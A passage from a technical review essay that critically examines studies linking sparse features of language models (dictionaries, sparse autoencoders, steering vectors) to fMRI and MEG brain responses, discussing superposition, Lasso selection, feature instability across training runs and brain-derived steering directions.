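In the example with three concepts, the vector (1, 1) could be one unit of place or one unit each of time and number. A sparse method represents it as place because that takes one atom instead of two. Time, number and place words then become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A regression on these vectors gives the first voxel the weights (0, 0, 3) and the second (3, 3, 0), and predicts both perfectly. No rotation or stretch of the original space could have achieved this, because the step from dense to sparse vectors is not linear.

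Zeng and Gallant applied the model to fMRI responses from people listening to stories. It predicted the responses as well as conventional dense models did. It also produced separate maps for time, space and number, concepts whose representations overlap in the cortex. The maps of different concepts had structured similarities.

These maps are better evidence for a shared direction than a whole-space score is, because each map pairs a named concept with a specific pattern of voxels. But the maps could overlap partly because concepts occur together in the stories. A sentence like "we drove ten miles in an hour" mentions a distance, a number and a time within about two seconds, and the blood-oxygen signal is too slow to separate them. Giving each concept its own dimension removes the overlap between directions in the model, but not the co-occurrence of concepts in the text.

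The sparse and dense models are equally accurate, which shows that the sparse version keeps the information that matters for prediction. But if voxels responded to separate atoms as neatly as in the table, we would expect the sparse model to do better, since the dense one can't fit such voxels. Perhaps having to estimate more weights from the same data cancelled the sparse model's advantage, or perhaps the voxels respond to mixtures that the dense model describes just as well. The main argument for the atoms is therefore their interpretability rather than a better fit to the brain.

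The argument about ratings applies here too. A "time" atom assigns a number to each word, and ratings of how much each word concerns time might produce the same map.

### Whether another dictionary would give other concepts

Such a method learns a set of atoms, called a dictionary, and the maps can only be as good as the dictionary. The method also assumes that the sparsest description is the correct one, which can be wrong. "Fortnight" involves both time and number, so in the two-dimensional example its vector would be (1, 1) and the method would misclassify it as a place.

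Larger spaces make this mistake avoidable. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) draws on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If a word contains at most k of n possible concepts and the concept directions are random, the number of dimensions needed for exact recovery grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). With 3,000 concepts and 5 in each word, this expression is about 32, so a 300-dimensional embedding is probably large enough. With 50 concepts in each word, it is about 205, and recovery could easily fail. The theory also assumes that the concept directions are known, whereas Zeng and Gallant's method has to learn them.

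Another assumption is that the amounts must be zero or positive. An atom can therefore be absent or present to some degree, but it can't range from one extreme to its opposite. A direction from tools to animals would tend to split into one atom for animals and another for tools, or into finer atoms for pets, insects and people. To get an animacy map, a researcher would have to choose a weight for each atom's map and add the maps together.

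Other methods would probably find at least partly different concepts. Many studies learn their dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a vector using a few features from a large learned set. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses SAE features of hidden states to predict brain responses. Liu and colleagues warn that SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) finds that SAEs miss concepts whose geometry doesn't match what the SAE's design assumes, for example because some concepts need more dimensions than others. It argues against the idea that one design could find every concept.

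*Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) divides word embeddings in yet another way, into several shorter vectors that each carry one kind of semantic information. It too maps the resulting units onto voxels, so a brain map for a unit is not evidence that the unit is the right one.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, more than 99.8% of its atoms met conditions under which a hidden state has only one sparse description, compared with 68.2% of features from published SAEs and 0.5% of individual neurons. Recovering the atoms reliably required an SAE above a certain size, so dictionaries may sometimes disagree because the SAEs are too small. But even if a hidden state has only one description in terms of these atoms, the atoms may not be the concepts that people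 use.

Because nobody has a list of the true concepts to check a dictionary against, *From superposition to sparse codes* uses a measure of interpretability as a proxy for success. That is reasonable for understanding a model, but it can mislead comparisons with the brain. If researchers prefer dictionaries whose atoms make sense to people, their brain maps will have sensible names whether or not the brain is organised that way. A useful check would be to learn several dictionaries of different sizes from different random starts and see whether they give roughly the same map for time.

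### How overlapping directions distort measured similarity

Superposition also affects comparisons that don't use weights. Suppose a second system holds the same three concepts in two dimensions, but with time at (1, 0), place at (0, 1) and number on the diagonal. Time and number are at right angles in the first system, while time and place are at right angles in the second. In both systems, the other two pairs have a cosine of 0.71. The correlation between the two systems' pairwise similarities is −0.5, even though both represent the same concepts.

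Liu and colleagues derive the general rule. Let c be the list of concept amounts in a word and let the columns of a matrix A be the concept directions, so that the system's response to the word is Ac. The similarity between two words, measured by the dot product, is then

(Acᵢ)·(Acⱼ) = cᵢᵀGcⱼ, where G = AᵀA

G is the table of dot products between the concept directions. For two systems a and b that represent the same concepts, with many words and concepts that vary independently, the correlation between their similarity tables is approximately

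Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²))

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result so that perfect agreement gives 1. The score depends only on the lengths of the concept directions and the angles between them. Rotating either system changes neither its G nor the score, but arranging the same concepts at different angles can lower the score a lot.

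The score falls further when there are more concepts relative to the number of dimensions. If n concepts have random, unrelated directions in two systems with m dimensions each, the expected correlation is roughly m/(m + n). For 1,000 concepts in 300 dimensions, this is about 0.23. Minnema and Herbelot's decoded vectors reached 0.25 after averaging over participants, so brains and GloVe could represent the same concepts despite the low correlation. They could also share only some concepts, since nobody knows how many either one represents and noise lowers the correlation too.

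In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the score can be higher for two systems that share only some of their features than for two that share all of them, if the second pair is more compressed. Compression also makes linear regression between the systems less accurate. When they trained SAEs on the compressed responses and compared the recovered features instead, they regained most of the lost similarity, provided there were enough dimensions to recover the features. They saw the same tendency in the vision models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's sparse features predicted the other's activity better than the first model's raw activity did.

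An earlier result for words is consistent with this. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) compared eight dense and eight sparse word models with fMRI and magnetic recordings for 60 words. For each kind of recording, the model with the closest similarity structure was sparse. In a pairwise matching test, though, the best models for the magnetic recordings were dense, so the advantage of sparse vectors depended on the measure.

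How well the theory applies to brains is uncertain. Liu and colleagues assume that both systems are in superposition and arrange their features in unrelated ways. They acknowledge that the second assumption may fail in vision, where cells with similar preferences, such as those for faces, occur across individuals and species. The derivation also treats concepts as independent, but real concepts occur together. A voxel can mix concepts even if single neurons don't.

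Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested the idea directly on fMRI data. They first showed how much superposition can lower a score that matches units one to one. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match in another mixes that feature equally with two other independent features, the two units correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58. If units in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while units in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best matches correlate at 0.5.

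Such differences arise even between networks with the same design and task. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. When both stored a feature, they usually spread it across their units differently. Comparing SAE features instead of units greatly improved the match at 16 and 32 units but worsened it at 8, where the networks had fewer features in common.

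For the brain comparison, they used four participants from the Natural Scenes Dataset and predicted responses in higher visual areas from two image-recognition networks. Replacing the networks' units with SAE features improved ridge predictions by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for the other in the participant they report in detail, with similar results for the rest. One would expect such a gain if some voxels respond to features that the networks store in superposition, but the team cautions that the SAEs may instead have constructed useful new features. In Zeng and Gallant's work on stories, by contrast, sparse vectors predicted responses only as well as dense ones.

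Longon and colleagues disentangled only the network's features, because they considered the voxel data too limited to train a reliable SAE. Linear regression doesn't need the voxels to be disentangled too, since it can recombine the network's features to match each voxel. The better score therefore doesn't show that the brain keeps those features apart.

They also mention evidence that brains and networks have "privileged axes", meaning that individual voxels or units have similar response profiles in different people or models. If so, the axes matter in some systems, but finding them requires a score that changes under rotation, such as one based on one-to-one matching. Longon and colleagues add that such axes need not be interpretable.

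### Looking at individual dimensions

*Back to the Feature*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, examines which embedding dimensions produce a language model's good fit to the brain. It used recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to a story. The same original dimensions of the model seemed to matter in different brain regions and at different times. The paper's explanation is that each dimension mixes several features, so the same dimensions can help predict responses in regions that respond to different features.

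The remedy combined an SAE with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes instead of their squares. Unlike ridge regression, the Lasso depends on the choice of axes. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1 under both methods. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has a penalty of 1 under ridge but 1.41 under the Lasso. The Lasso therefore favours explanations that use few dimensions, which makes sense only if the dimensions are meaningful.

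With this combination, different features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus, which helps process speech sounds, and in the inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area. The features that predicted activity also differed before and after a word began.

This is good evidence that a single overall score can hide differences between regions. The exact lists of features are less reliable, because when two features are strongly correlated, the Lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and small changes in the data can reverse the choice. Two regions could then seem to use different features while responding to the same information. The study with 35 yes/no questions used stability selection for a similar problem. This method repeats the selection on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the features it consistently selects.

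## Sparse language-model features that predict brain responses: Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026

Unlike Zeng and Gallant, who used fixed word embeddings, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute worked with hidden states, which depend on context. They wanted to know which of a language model's features predict each voxel's response, and whether those features are broad or highly specific.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

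A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder uses f to produce x̂, an approximation of the original:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The function σ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. Each feature has a row in Wₑ, which determines how strongly the feature responds to a hidden state, and a column in W_d, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both to keep the reconstruction accurate while only a few features are active at a time. The study's main autoencoder turned 2,304 numbers into 32,768 feature values, most of them zero for any given word.

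Training an autoencoder to keep few features active can split broad concepts into narrower ones. Suppose the hidden state for a comma is the sum of a "punctuation" direction and a "comma" direction, and that full stops and question marks work the same way. An autoencoder could represent each mark with two features, one general and one specific. But a single feature that combines both directions could represent the same mark with fewer active features, so training favours separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general.

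Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe this splitting in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), along with a related problem in which a broad feature survives but doesn't respond to some of the words it should cover. In a model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" because another feature was specific to that name. If animacy is split among narrower features, the autoencoder may have no single feature for it even though the model has an animacy direction.

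Their remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the hidden state several times, each time with a larger set of features. The one in this study has five nested sets, made up of the first 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features, and training essentially minimises the sum of the five errors:

‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₃₂₇₆₈‖²

The first 128 features are used in every reconstruction, while those after number 8,192 are used only in the last one. The first 128 are too few to include one for each punctuation mark, so they tend to represent punctuation in general, and later features add the detail. Lower-numbered features therefore tend to be more general.

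### Eight people and 200 sentences

The scans came from an earlier study by Tuckute and colleagues. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner, which is stronger than the 3-tesla scanners common in research. The sentences did not form passages and all had the same number of words, so neither position in a passage nor word count can explain the results. Lepori and colleagues averaged the three responses to each sentence and concentrated on voxels in the left hemisphere that responded reliably.

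They ran the same sentences through gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and passed its layer 12 hidden states through the autoencoder. They then averaged each feature's activation over the tokens (words or fragments of words) in each sentence.

They also included surprisal, which measures how unexpected a sentence's words are, as a separate predictor. If the model assigns probability p to a word before seeing it, the word's surprisal is −log p. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/1000 has a surprisal of about 10. A sentence's surprisal is the average over its tokens.

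There were far more features than sentences, so the regression needed several steps. Lepori and colleagues first kept the 8,000 features most strongly related to the voxel's response. They then used the Lasso to select a few of these, and ridge regression to predict the response from the selected features and surprisal. They held out a fifth of the sentences at a time from all these steps and tested the predictions on them. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses, relative to the noise ceiling.

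The Lasso can drop features because it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight, stopping at zero. If the variables are standardised and the features are uncorrelated, a feature whose correlation with the voxel is r gets a weight of size |r| − α, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.2, a feature with a correlation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.3, and one with a correlation of 0.15 is dropped. The remaining weights are too small by 0.2, which is one reason to refit them with ridge regression.

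Tuckute and colleagues had found two patterns that describe much of the variation in responses to these sentences. One follows how hard a sentence is to process, and the other follows how abstract or concrete its meaning is. For each person, Lepori and colleagues selected 20 voxels from each end of each pattern. They added 20 "ghost" voxels, which respond reliably but follow neither pattern. They separately analyzed five regions of the language network.

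### Scenes, emotions and people

About 18 Matryoshka features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the full hidden states. They did better than Zeng and Gallant's 1,000 atoms, although the atoms came from work on stories and ignore context. All the feature sets outperformed a control that paired responses with the features of the wrong sentences.

To find out what each selected feature represents, Lepori and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it most strongly and labelled the feature by hand.

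| Feature | Label | Where the regressions selected it |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | Scenes and locations | 156 of 160 abstract voxels, with a negative weight |
| 40 | Emotions and relationships | 144 of 160 abstract voxels, with a positive weight |
| 94 | People involved in events | Abstract voxels, with a negative weight, but not reliably in concrete ones |
| 49 | Possessive pronouns | A group of ghost voxels, with a positive weight |
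| 44, 71 | Number of tokens | Many voxels in the language network |

A negative weight means that the predicted response falls as the feature becomes more active, so the abstract voxels respond less to sentences about places. This fits what was already known about these voxels, but the features also add detail that a single scale from concrete to abstract would not reveal. Feature 94, for example, helps predict the responses of abstract voxels but does not have the opposite effect on predictions for concrete ones.

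Lepori and colleagues chose the 160 voxels because their responses to the same 200 sentences followed one shared pattern, so any feature that tracks that pattern is likely to appear in most of them. The count of 156 out of 160 is therefore closer to one finding about the pattern than to 156 findings about separate voxels in eight brains.

The labels are also uncertain. One text that strongly activates feature 79 is about a car crashing into a ditch, and another is about an apartment complex's new dog park. Both describe scenes, but they also sound like local news and mention physical objects. A voxel that responds less to concrete sentences could have a negative weight for a feature with any of these meanings.

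Lepori and colleagues checked how stable the selection was by repeating it on two separate halves of the sentences. Of the 15 most frequently selected features in each half, 11 were the same. For individual voxels, of all the features selected in either half, only 24% were selected in both for abstract voxels and 19% for concrete ones. If a voxel's two lists are equally long, they share about 39% of their features for abstract voxels and 32% for concrete ones. That is far more than chance would produce with so many candidates, but still too little overlap for any single voxel's list to be reliable.

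### What surprisal and token count explain

Adding features to surprisal did not significantly improve predictions for the voxels that respond most to hard sentences. This expected result served as a check on the method, because the pattern used to choose these voxels was already known to follow surprisal.

In the language network, surprisal alone again did about as well as surprisal plus features in the middle frontal gyrus, but the features clearly improved prediction in the two temporal regions. Lepori and colleagues found the same contrast in five people who read 1,000 sentences and in recordings of people listening to nine stories. In all three data sets, the features helped least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal region.

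Surprisal is one number per sentence and doesn't depend on what the sentence is about. If a region's response tracks surprisal, a language model can predict it well even when none of the model's concept directions has a counterpart in that region. Comparing the model's full prediction score with the score from surprisal alone reveals such cases, but only those due to surprisal.

Features 44 and 71 also seem to have a simple role. They respond to the first token of a sentence, so their average over the sentence measures its length in tokens. If such a feature has an activation of 60 on the first token and 0 on the rest, its average is 6 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 4 for a sentence of 15. All the sentences have the same number of words, so those with more tokens usually contain more rare words, which the model splits into several tokens.

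Feature 44 was one of the two features selected most often in the language network, along with feature 79. So a set of features that appears interpretable can still include a stand-in for word frequency, even when surprisal is a separate predictor. Lepori and colleagues identify these features openly, but the same information would have been much harder to notice in a dense hidden state.

### Do the same features work in other people?

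Lepori and colleagues tested whether voxels share features by using the features selected for one voxel to predict the response of another. They refitted the weights but kept each weight's sign, so a feature that predicted a lower response in the first voxel could not predict a higher response in the second.

Across 2,296 voxels in the language network, pairs of voxels had an average score of 0.61 when both came from the same person and 0.49 when they came from different people. Pairs from the same region scored almost the same (0.51) as pairs from different regions (0.50). Lepori and colleagues conclude that the language network draws on a largely shared set of features.

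These scores are probably too high. The analysis selected features for the first voxel using all 200 sentences, including those later used to test the second voxel. For six of the eight people, it also kept only the best-predicted half of the voxels in each region. Surprisal was always among the predictors, so some transfer would occur even if the selected features were useless.

The gap between 0.61 and 0.49 may exaggerate how much people differ. Two voxels in one person share noise, for instance when attention lapses during a sentence. Features chosen to fit that noise in one voxel would also help predict the other, but would not help predict a voxel in another person.

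The ghost voxels better test whether a set of features describes something real. Most were hard to predict with any features, but 32 of the 160 formed a group whose features transferred well from one voxel to another. Ten features were typical of this group, including those for emotions, people and pronouns. Lepori and colleagues then looked for the same profile in 1,490 other ghost voxels. The ten features predicted 275 of these well. They counted a voxel as matching if at least seven of the ten weights had the expected sign.

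In five people, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80%) lay in the left temporoparietal junction, an area linked to thinking about what other people believe or want. Only 20 of the 86 voxels that were well predicted but didn't match (23%) lay there. The search didn't use location, so it could easily have failed to find this concentration.

The other three people had only 11 well-predicted voxels between them, so their scans may have been too noisy to show the profile. Lepori and colleagues also caution that they ran no separate test to locate each person's area for thinking about other minds. This result is still their best evidence that sparse features can reveal what an unfamiliar group of voxels responds to. However, the profile consists of ten features, and a simple rating of how much each sentence concerns people might find the same voxels.

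### A map predicted in advance

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) predicted which kinds of feature would matter where in the brain, which left less freedom to interpret the results afterwards. They used public scans of eight people, each of whom had listened to about six hours of stories, and trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B.

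Lepori, Kay and Tuckute used three earlier neuroscience studies to make a table of five semantic categories by five brain regions. They marked the 10 of its 25 cells where a category's features should predict responses best. For example, features for emotion should predict responses best in the anterior temporal and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and features for places in the angular gyrus and posterior temporal cortex. The researchers then measured how well each category's features predicted responses in each region.

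The rank correlation between the marked cells and the measured scores was 0.72. Because the prediction only distinguishes marked from unmarked cells, the correlation could be at most about 0.85. A correlation of 0.72 means that a marked cell had a higher score than an unmarked one in about 92% of comparisons. Seven cells were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and six of these were marked, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

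This is a stricter test than naming features after seeing the results, but the prediction was less independent than Guo and colleagues suggest. Alexander Huth co-authored two of the three earlier studies and the data set. One marked cell, for events in the inferior frontal cortex, is based on only one study, although the stated rule requires two. Dropping it would probably not weaken the result, because the paper doesn't highlight that cell. The paper also lists eight marked cells as part of the significant pattern, which can't be right if only six were significant.

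The labels are a bigger concern. GPT-4 sorted the features into five broad types (semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, and other) using the 20 tokens that activated each one most. Two graduate students then checked the labels for 500 features. Guo and colleagues put the disagreement at 14%, but their table of results implies about 21%. More importantly, the 0.72 depends on a further division of the semantic features into categories such as emotion and events, and they report human agreement only for the broad types.

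They tested how sensitive the result is to labelling errors. Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered the correlation to 0.58, and two other ways of grouping the features gave 0.61 and 0.54. Random errors therefore seem unlikely to have produced the match. A systematic bias could still have produced it if GPT-4 tends to group features the way neuroscientists group words.

They also repeated the analysis with three alternatives to semantic features.

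| Predictors | Correlation with the predicted map | Significant cells out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic features | 0.72 | 7 |
| Principal components | 0.38 | 3 |
| Ratings of single words | 0.31 | 2 |
| Random features | 0.04 | 0 |

The ratings of single words are the most relevant comparison, because the model's features would be unnecessary if human ratings could match them. But the ratings covered only concreteness, two aspects of emotion, and how social a word's meaning is. None measured events or places, two of the five categories, or took account of context. Ratings of words in context, such as those Kolling and colleagues obtained from language models, would be a fairer comparison.

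In another control, Guo and colleagues replaced the semantic features with their average values and found that the variance explained fell by 0.14. The full model had explained only 0.092, so its predictions must have become worse than always guessing the average response. Much of that drop came from giving the regression inputs it wasn't fitted to. When they refitted the regression without the semantic features, the variance explained fell by about 0.055, which is a better estimate of what those features contribute.

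The study can't answer the question about animacy because it groups concreteness and animacy in one category. One of its example features responds to "dog", "house", "car", "table" and "tree". A region could match this category perfectly without distinguishing a dog from a table.

### Retraining the autoencoder

An autoencoder retrained from scratch may not learn feature 79 again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

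Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features. Each had about 32,000. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear and accurate descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to people may not appear in another training run.

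Even features counted as shared can differ a lot, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If the directions for animacy and size are at right angles, a direction that combines them equally has a cosine of 0.71 with animacy. By this rule, "animate" and "animate and large" would count as the same feature.

How much this matters depends on which features are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, and removing them worsened the model's next-word predictions much more. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

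As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same part of the space in every run, so they were not just noise. But each run divided that part up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and another 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the 80 but found different directions within the plane each time. Sparse features therefore avoid the rotation problem only where the data favour one set of axes over the others.

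The nested design doesn't remove this uncertainty. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) retrained smaller Matryoshka autoencoders nine times on the model and layer that Lepori and colleagues used. In those with fixed set sizes, the order of the first 128 features was essentially random between runs, because training treats all the features within a set alike. The number 79 is therefore evidence only that the feature belongs to the most general set.

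Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also note that nesting doesn't ensure that the same useful features recur. Using the same model and layer, they found a core of 197 features that stayed useful over repeated rounds of training. But they copied the encoder directions of the best features from each round into the next, so this doesn't show that independent runs would find the same core.

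Features can also point in the same direction but have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared the effect of removing a feature from a vision network with the effect of removing its closest match from another training run. The two removals changed the network's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the network, layer and number of features.

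Lepori and colleagues drew their interpretations from a single Matryoshka autoencoder. Feature 79 is probably among the more stable features, since it belongs to the most general set, but they didn't test this. Guo and colleagues trained their autoencoder from three random starts and report that their scores hardly varied. This suggests that categories pooling many features are stable, but it doesn't show that any single feature is. Repeating the 200-sentence analysis with several autoencoders would need no new scans and would show whether each run yields a feature for scenes and whether that feature's weight in abstract voxels is always negative.

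### Why general features predict best

The regressions for the language network selected mostly from the first 128 features, just 0.4% of the total. Regressions using only these 128 also predicted responses better than regressions using all the others. Lepori and colleagues found the same bias towards general features in the story data. They see this as a sign of "partial overlap" between the features that organise language in the brain and in the model.

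Lepori and colleagues checked whether the difference arises only because specific features are rarely active, which would give them little chance to predict anything from 200 sentences. Each of the five sets adds a similar number of features (37 to 51) that are active in at least 50 sentences, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

But the later sets also add thousands of rarely active features, which make it harder for the Lasso to find the useful ones. With 200 sentences, about 5% of unrelated features will correlate with a voxel at 0.14 or more in either direction. That is about 6 of the 122 active features in the first set, but more than 500 of the roughly 10,800 active features outside it. A fairer comparison would give each set the same number of candidate features, all active in a similar number of sentences.

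Pooling many neurons in one voxel may also favour general features. If some neurons respond only to dogs and others only to cats, a feature for animals could predict the voxel best even though no neuron is broadly tuned. This works only if neurons with related preferences lie close together, so the result may be better evidence of how the brain arranges specific concepts than of whether it uses general ones.

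Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that coarse features could have been irrelevant to the brain and failed to predict its responses. This is a fair point and rules out the idea that any broad features would predict them, but it doesn't show that the brain divides meaning along the same lines as the autoencoder. The most general features are those that best reconstruct the hidden states, and they include the two that track token count.

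"Partial overlap" is therefore reasonable if it means that brain responses and hidden states both vary with a few broad properties of sentences, such as whether they concern places, emotions or people. This is more specific than a single score for the whole space, and it agrees with the low-dimensional map that Antonello and colleagues found in 2021. It does not imply shared directions, because the same properties could vary along different axes in the brain, and perhaps even in another autoencoder for the same model.

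## Changing the model or the brain response to test a fitted link

In the 200-sentence study, a feature for scenes and locations helped to predict the responses of nearly all the voxels that respond more to abstract sentences. This doesn't show whether the language model uses the feature when it writes about places, or whether people use those voxels when they read about places. A regression can pick up any signal that varies with a concept, even if the brain or the model doesn't use that signal. For example, a person's heart may beat faster when they read about snakes, so a decoder could partly recover "dangerous" from their pulse, but slowing their heart would not make them forget that snakes are dangerous.

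To find out whether a system uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see what else changes. This is easy in a language model, because they can steer it by adding a vector to its hidden states while it generates text. It is much harder in healthy people, so most experiments change the brain response indirectly, by changing what people read.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

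The direction that best reads a concept from a hidden state may be a poor direction for changing that concept. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is a word's animacy plus some noise, and the second is a tenth of the same noise. Subtracting ten times the second number from the first removes the noise, so the best direction for reading animacy is (1, −10). Animals and tools differ on average only in the first number, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is about 0.1. If later layers use only the first number for animacy, moving the hidden state along the reading direction has about a tenth of the effect of moving it the same distance along the mean difference.

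Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language*, looked for this effect in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and Σ records how hidden states vary within each kind. A small λ corrects for noise, as in the example, while a very large λ leaves only the mean difference. They scaled every push to have the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than reading did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

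Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied what limits steering in four models, using 50 concepts. For a small push, the change in the total probability of a concept's words is roughly the product of three numbers: how much the push affects the model's output, how easily the concept's words can gain probability in the current text, and how far the push favours those words over others. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at a time, or about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the text. Linear probes (regressions or classifiers that read a concept from hidden states) often found directions with little effect on the output.

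The second of the three numbers is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability the model already gives to the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50% but only about 0.1 when P is 1%. The same push towards animals could therefore have five times the effect in a text where an animal word is already likely, so one failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that the direction has no effect on the model.

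A regression that predicts brain responses from a language model's hidden states also produces directions for reading information from those states. The regression alone doesn't show whether the model uses those directions.

### Steering along directions fitted to brain recordings

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, tested this question with recordings of the brain's magnetic field (MEG) from 12 people listening to 60 Chinese stories. Andric measured how closely the rhythms at different sensors were synchronized in two-second windows, then compressed each window's pattern to 128 numbers.

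Andric next gave each word its own brain pattern, using ridge regression to predict the recorded patterns from three properties of the text: a word's frequency, its part of speech, and how much the embedding from a GPT model changed at that point. Andric averaged the predicted patterns for each word to make its entry in a "brain atlas", then divided the atlas into 20 axes using independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary as independently as possible. Andric named some of the axes by comparing them with lists of word properties.

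A second ridge regression predicted each word's position on these axes from the hidden states of TinyLlama, a small open language model. This gave a list of weights w for each axis. To steer the model, Andric replaced each hidden state h at one layer with

h + αw/‖w‖

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. The model continued 50 prompts at strengths from −5 to 5. The main test was whether the axis linked to word frequency would make TinyLlama choose more common words.

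| Direction added at layer 11 | Shift in word frequency (d) | Change in perplexity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency axis from the brain atlas | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Average for common words minus average for rare words | 1.67 | −0.07 |
| Text-only frequency probe | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | – |

Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and lower perplexity means the text is easier for a language model to predict. The brain-derived direction clearly worked, though only about half as well as the mean difference, which needs no brain data. The brain-derived direction also lowered perplexity slightly, while the mean difference had no significant effect on it.

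The random direction had no effect, so not every push of this size changes word frequency. But Andric reports only one random-direction run for the frequency axis. Testing many random directions would show how unusual a shift of 0.92 is.

The cosine between the brain-derived direction and the mean difference was 0.01. TinyLlama's hidden states have 2,048 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.02 away from zero. Andric suggests that the model has several frequency-related directions and that the one from the brain is more "naturalistic". A simpler explanation is that the brain-derived direction consists of regression weights, which can be almost at right angles to a mean difference even when both come from the same data, as the two-number example shows.

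### What the recordings contributed

The main problem with this experiment is that the brain patterns were themselves predicted from text. Suppose "camel" and "wagon" had the same frequency, part of speech and embedding change, and followed similar words. The atlas would give them the same pattern even if the recorded brain responses to them clearly differed. The recordings set the weight of each text property, but they can't add a distinction that the properties lack.

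Word frequency was one of those properties, so an axis of the atlas would be expected to follow it. When Andric rebuilt the atlas without word frequency, the correlation for the frequency axis fell to 0.19. Andric acknowledges this and calls the axis "supervised rather than emergent". The steering result therefore mainly shows that an indirectly recovered direction for word frequency can change how common a model's words are.

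Andric offers the text-only probe as evidence against circularity. The probe shifted word frequency the wrong way and made the text less fluent, so deriving the direction from brain data seems to have helped. But the mean difference, which also came only from text, did better than the brain axis. The probe may just have been a bad steering direction, as probes often are.

The atlas also has an axis for animacy, but it is not good evidence that the brain's response to animacy guided the model. The axis separated animate from inanimate words (d = 0.53) after Andric controlled for frequency, surprisal and word length, and pushing along it slightly raised the share of animate words in TinyLlama's output (d = 0.17). However, an atlas built only from frequency and part of speech closely reproduced the axis, with a correlation of at least 0.82. The controls did not include part of speech, so the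 axis may reflect differences between, for example, names and common nouns.

A useful control would repeat the whole procedure with brain recordings from the wrong stories. If the resulting axes steered TinyLlama as well as the original ones, the match between the words and the brain activity would have contributed nothing to the steering.

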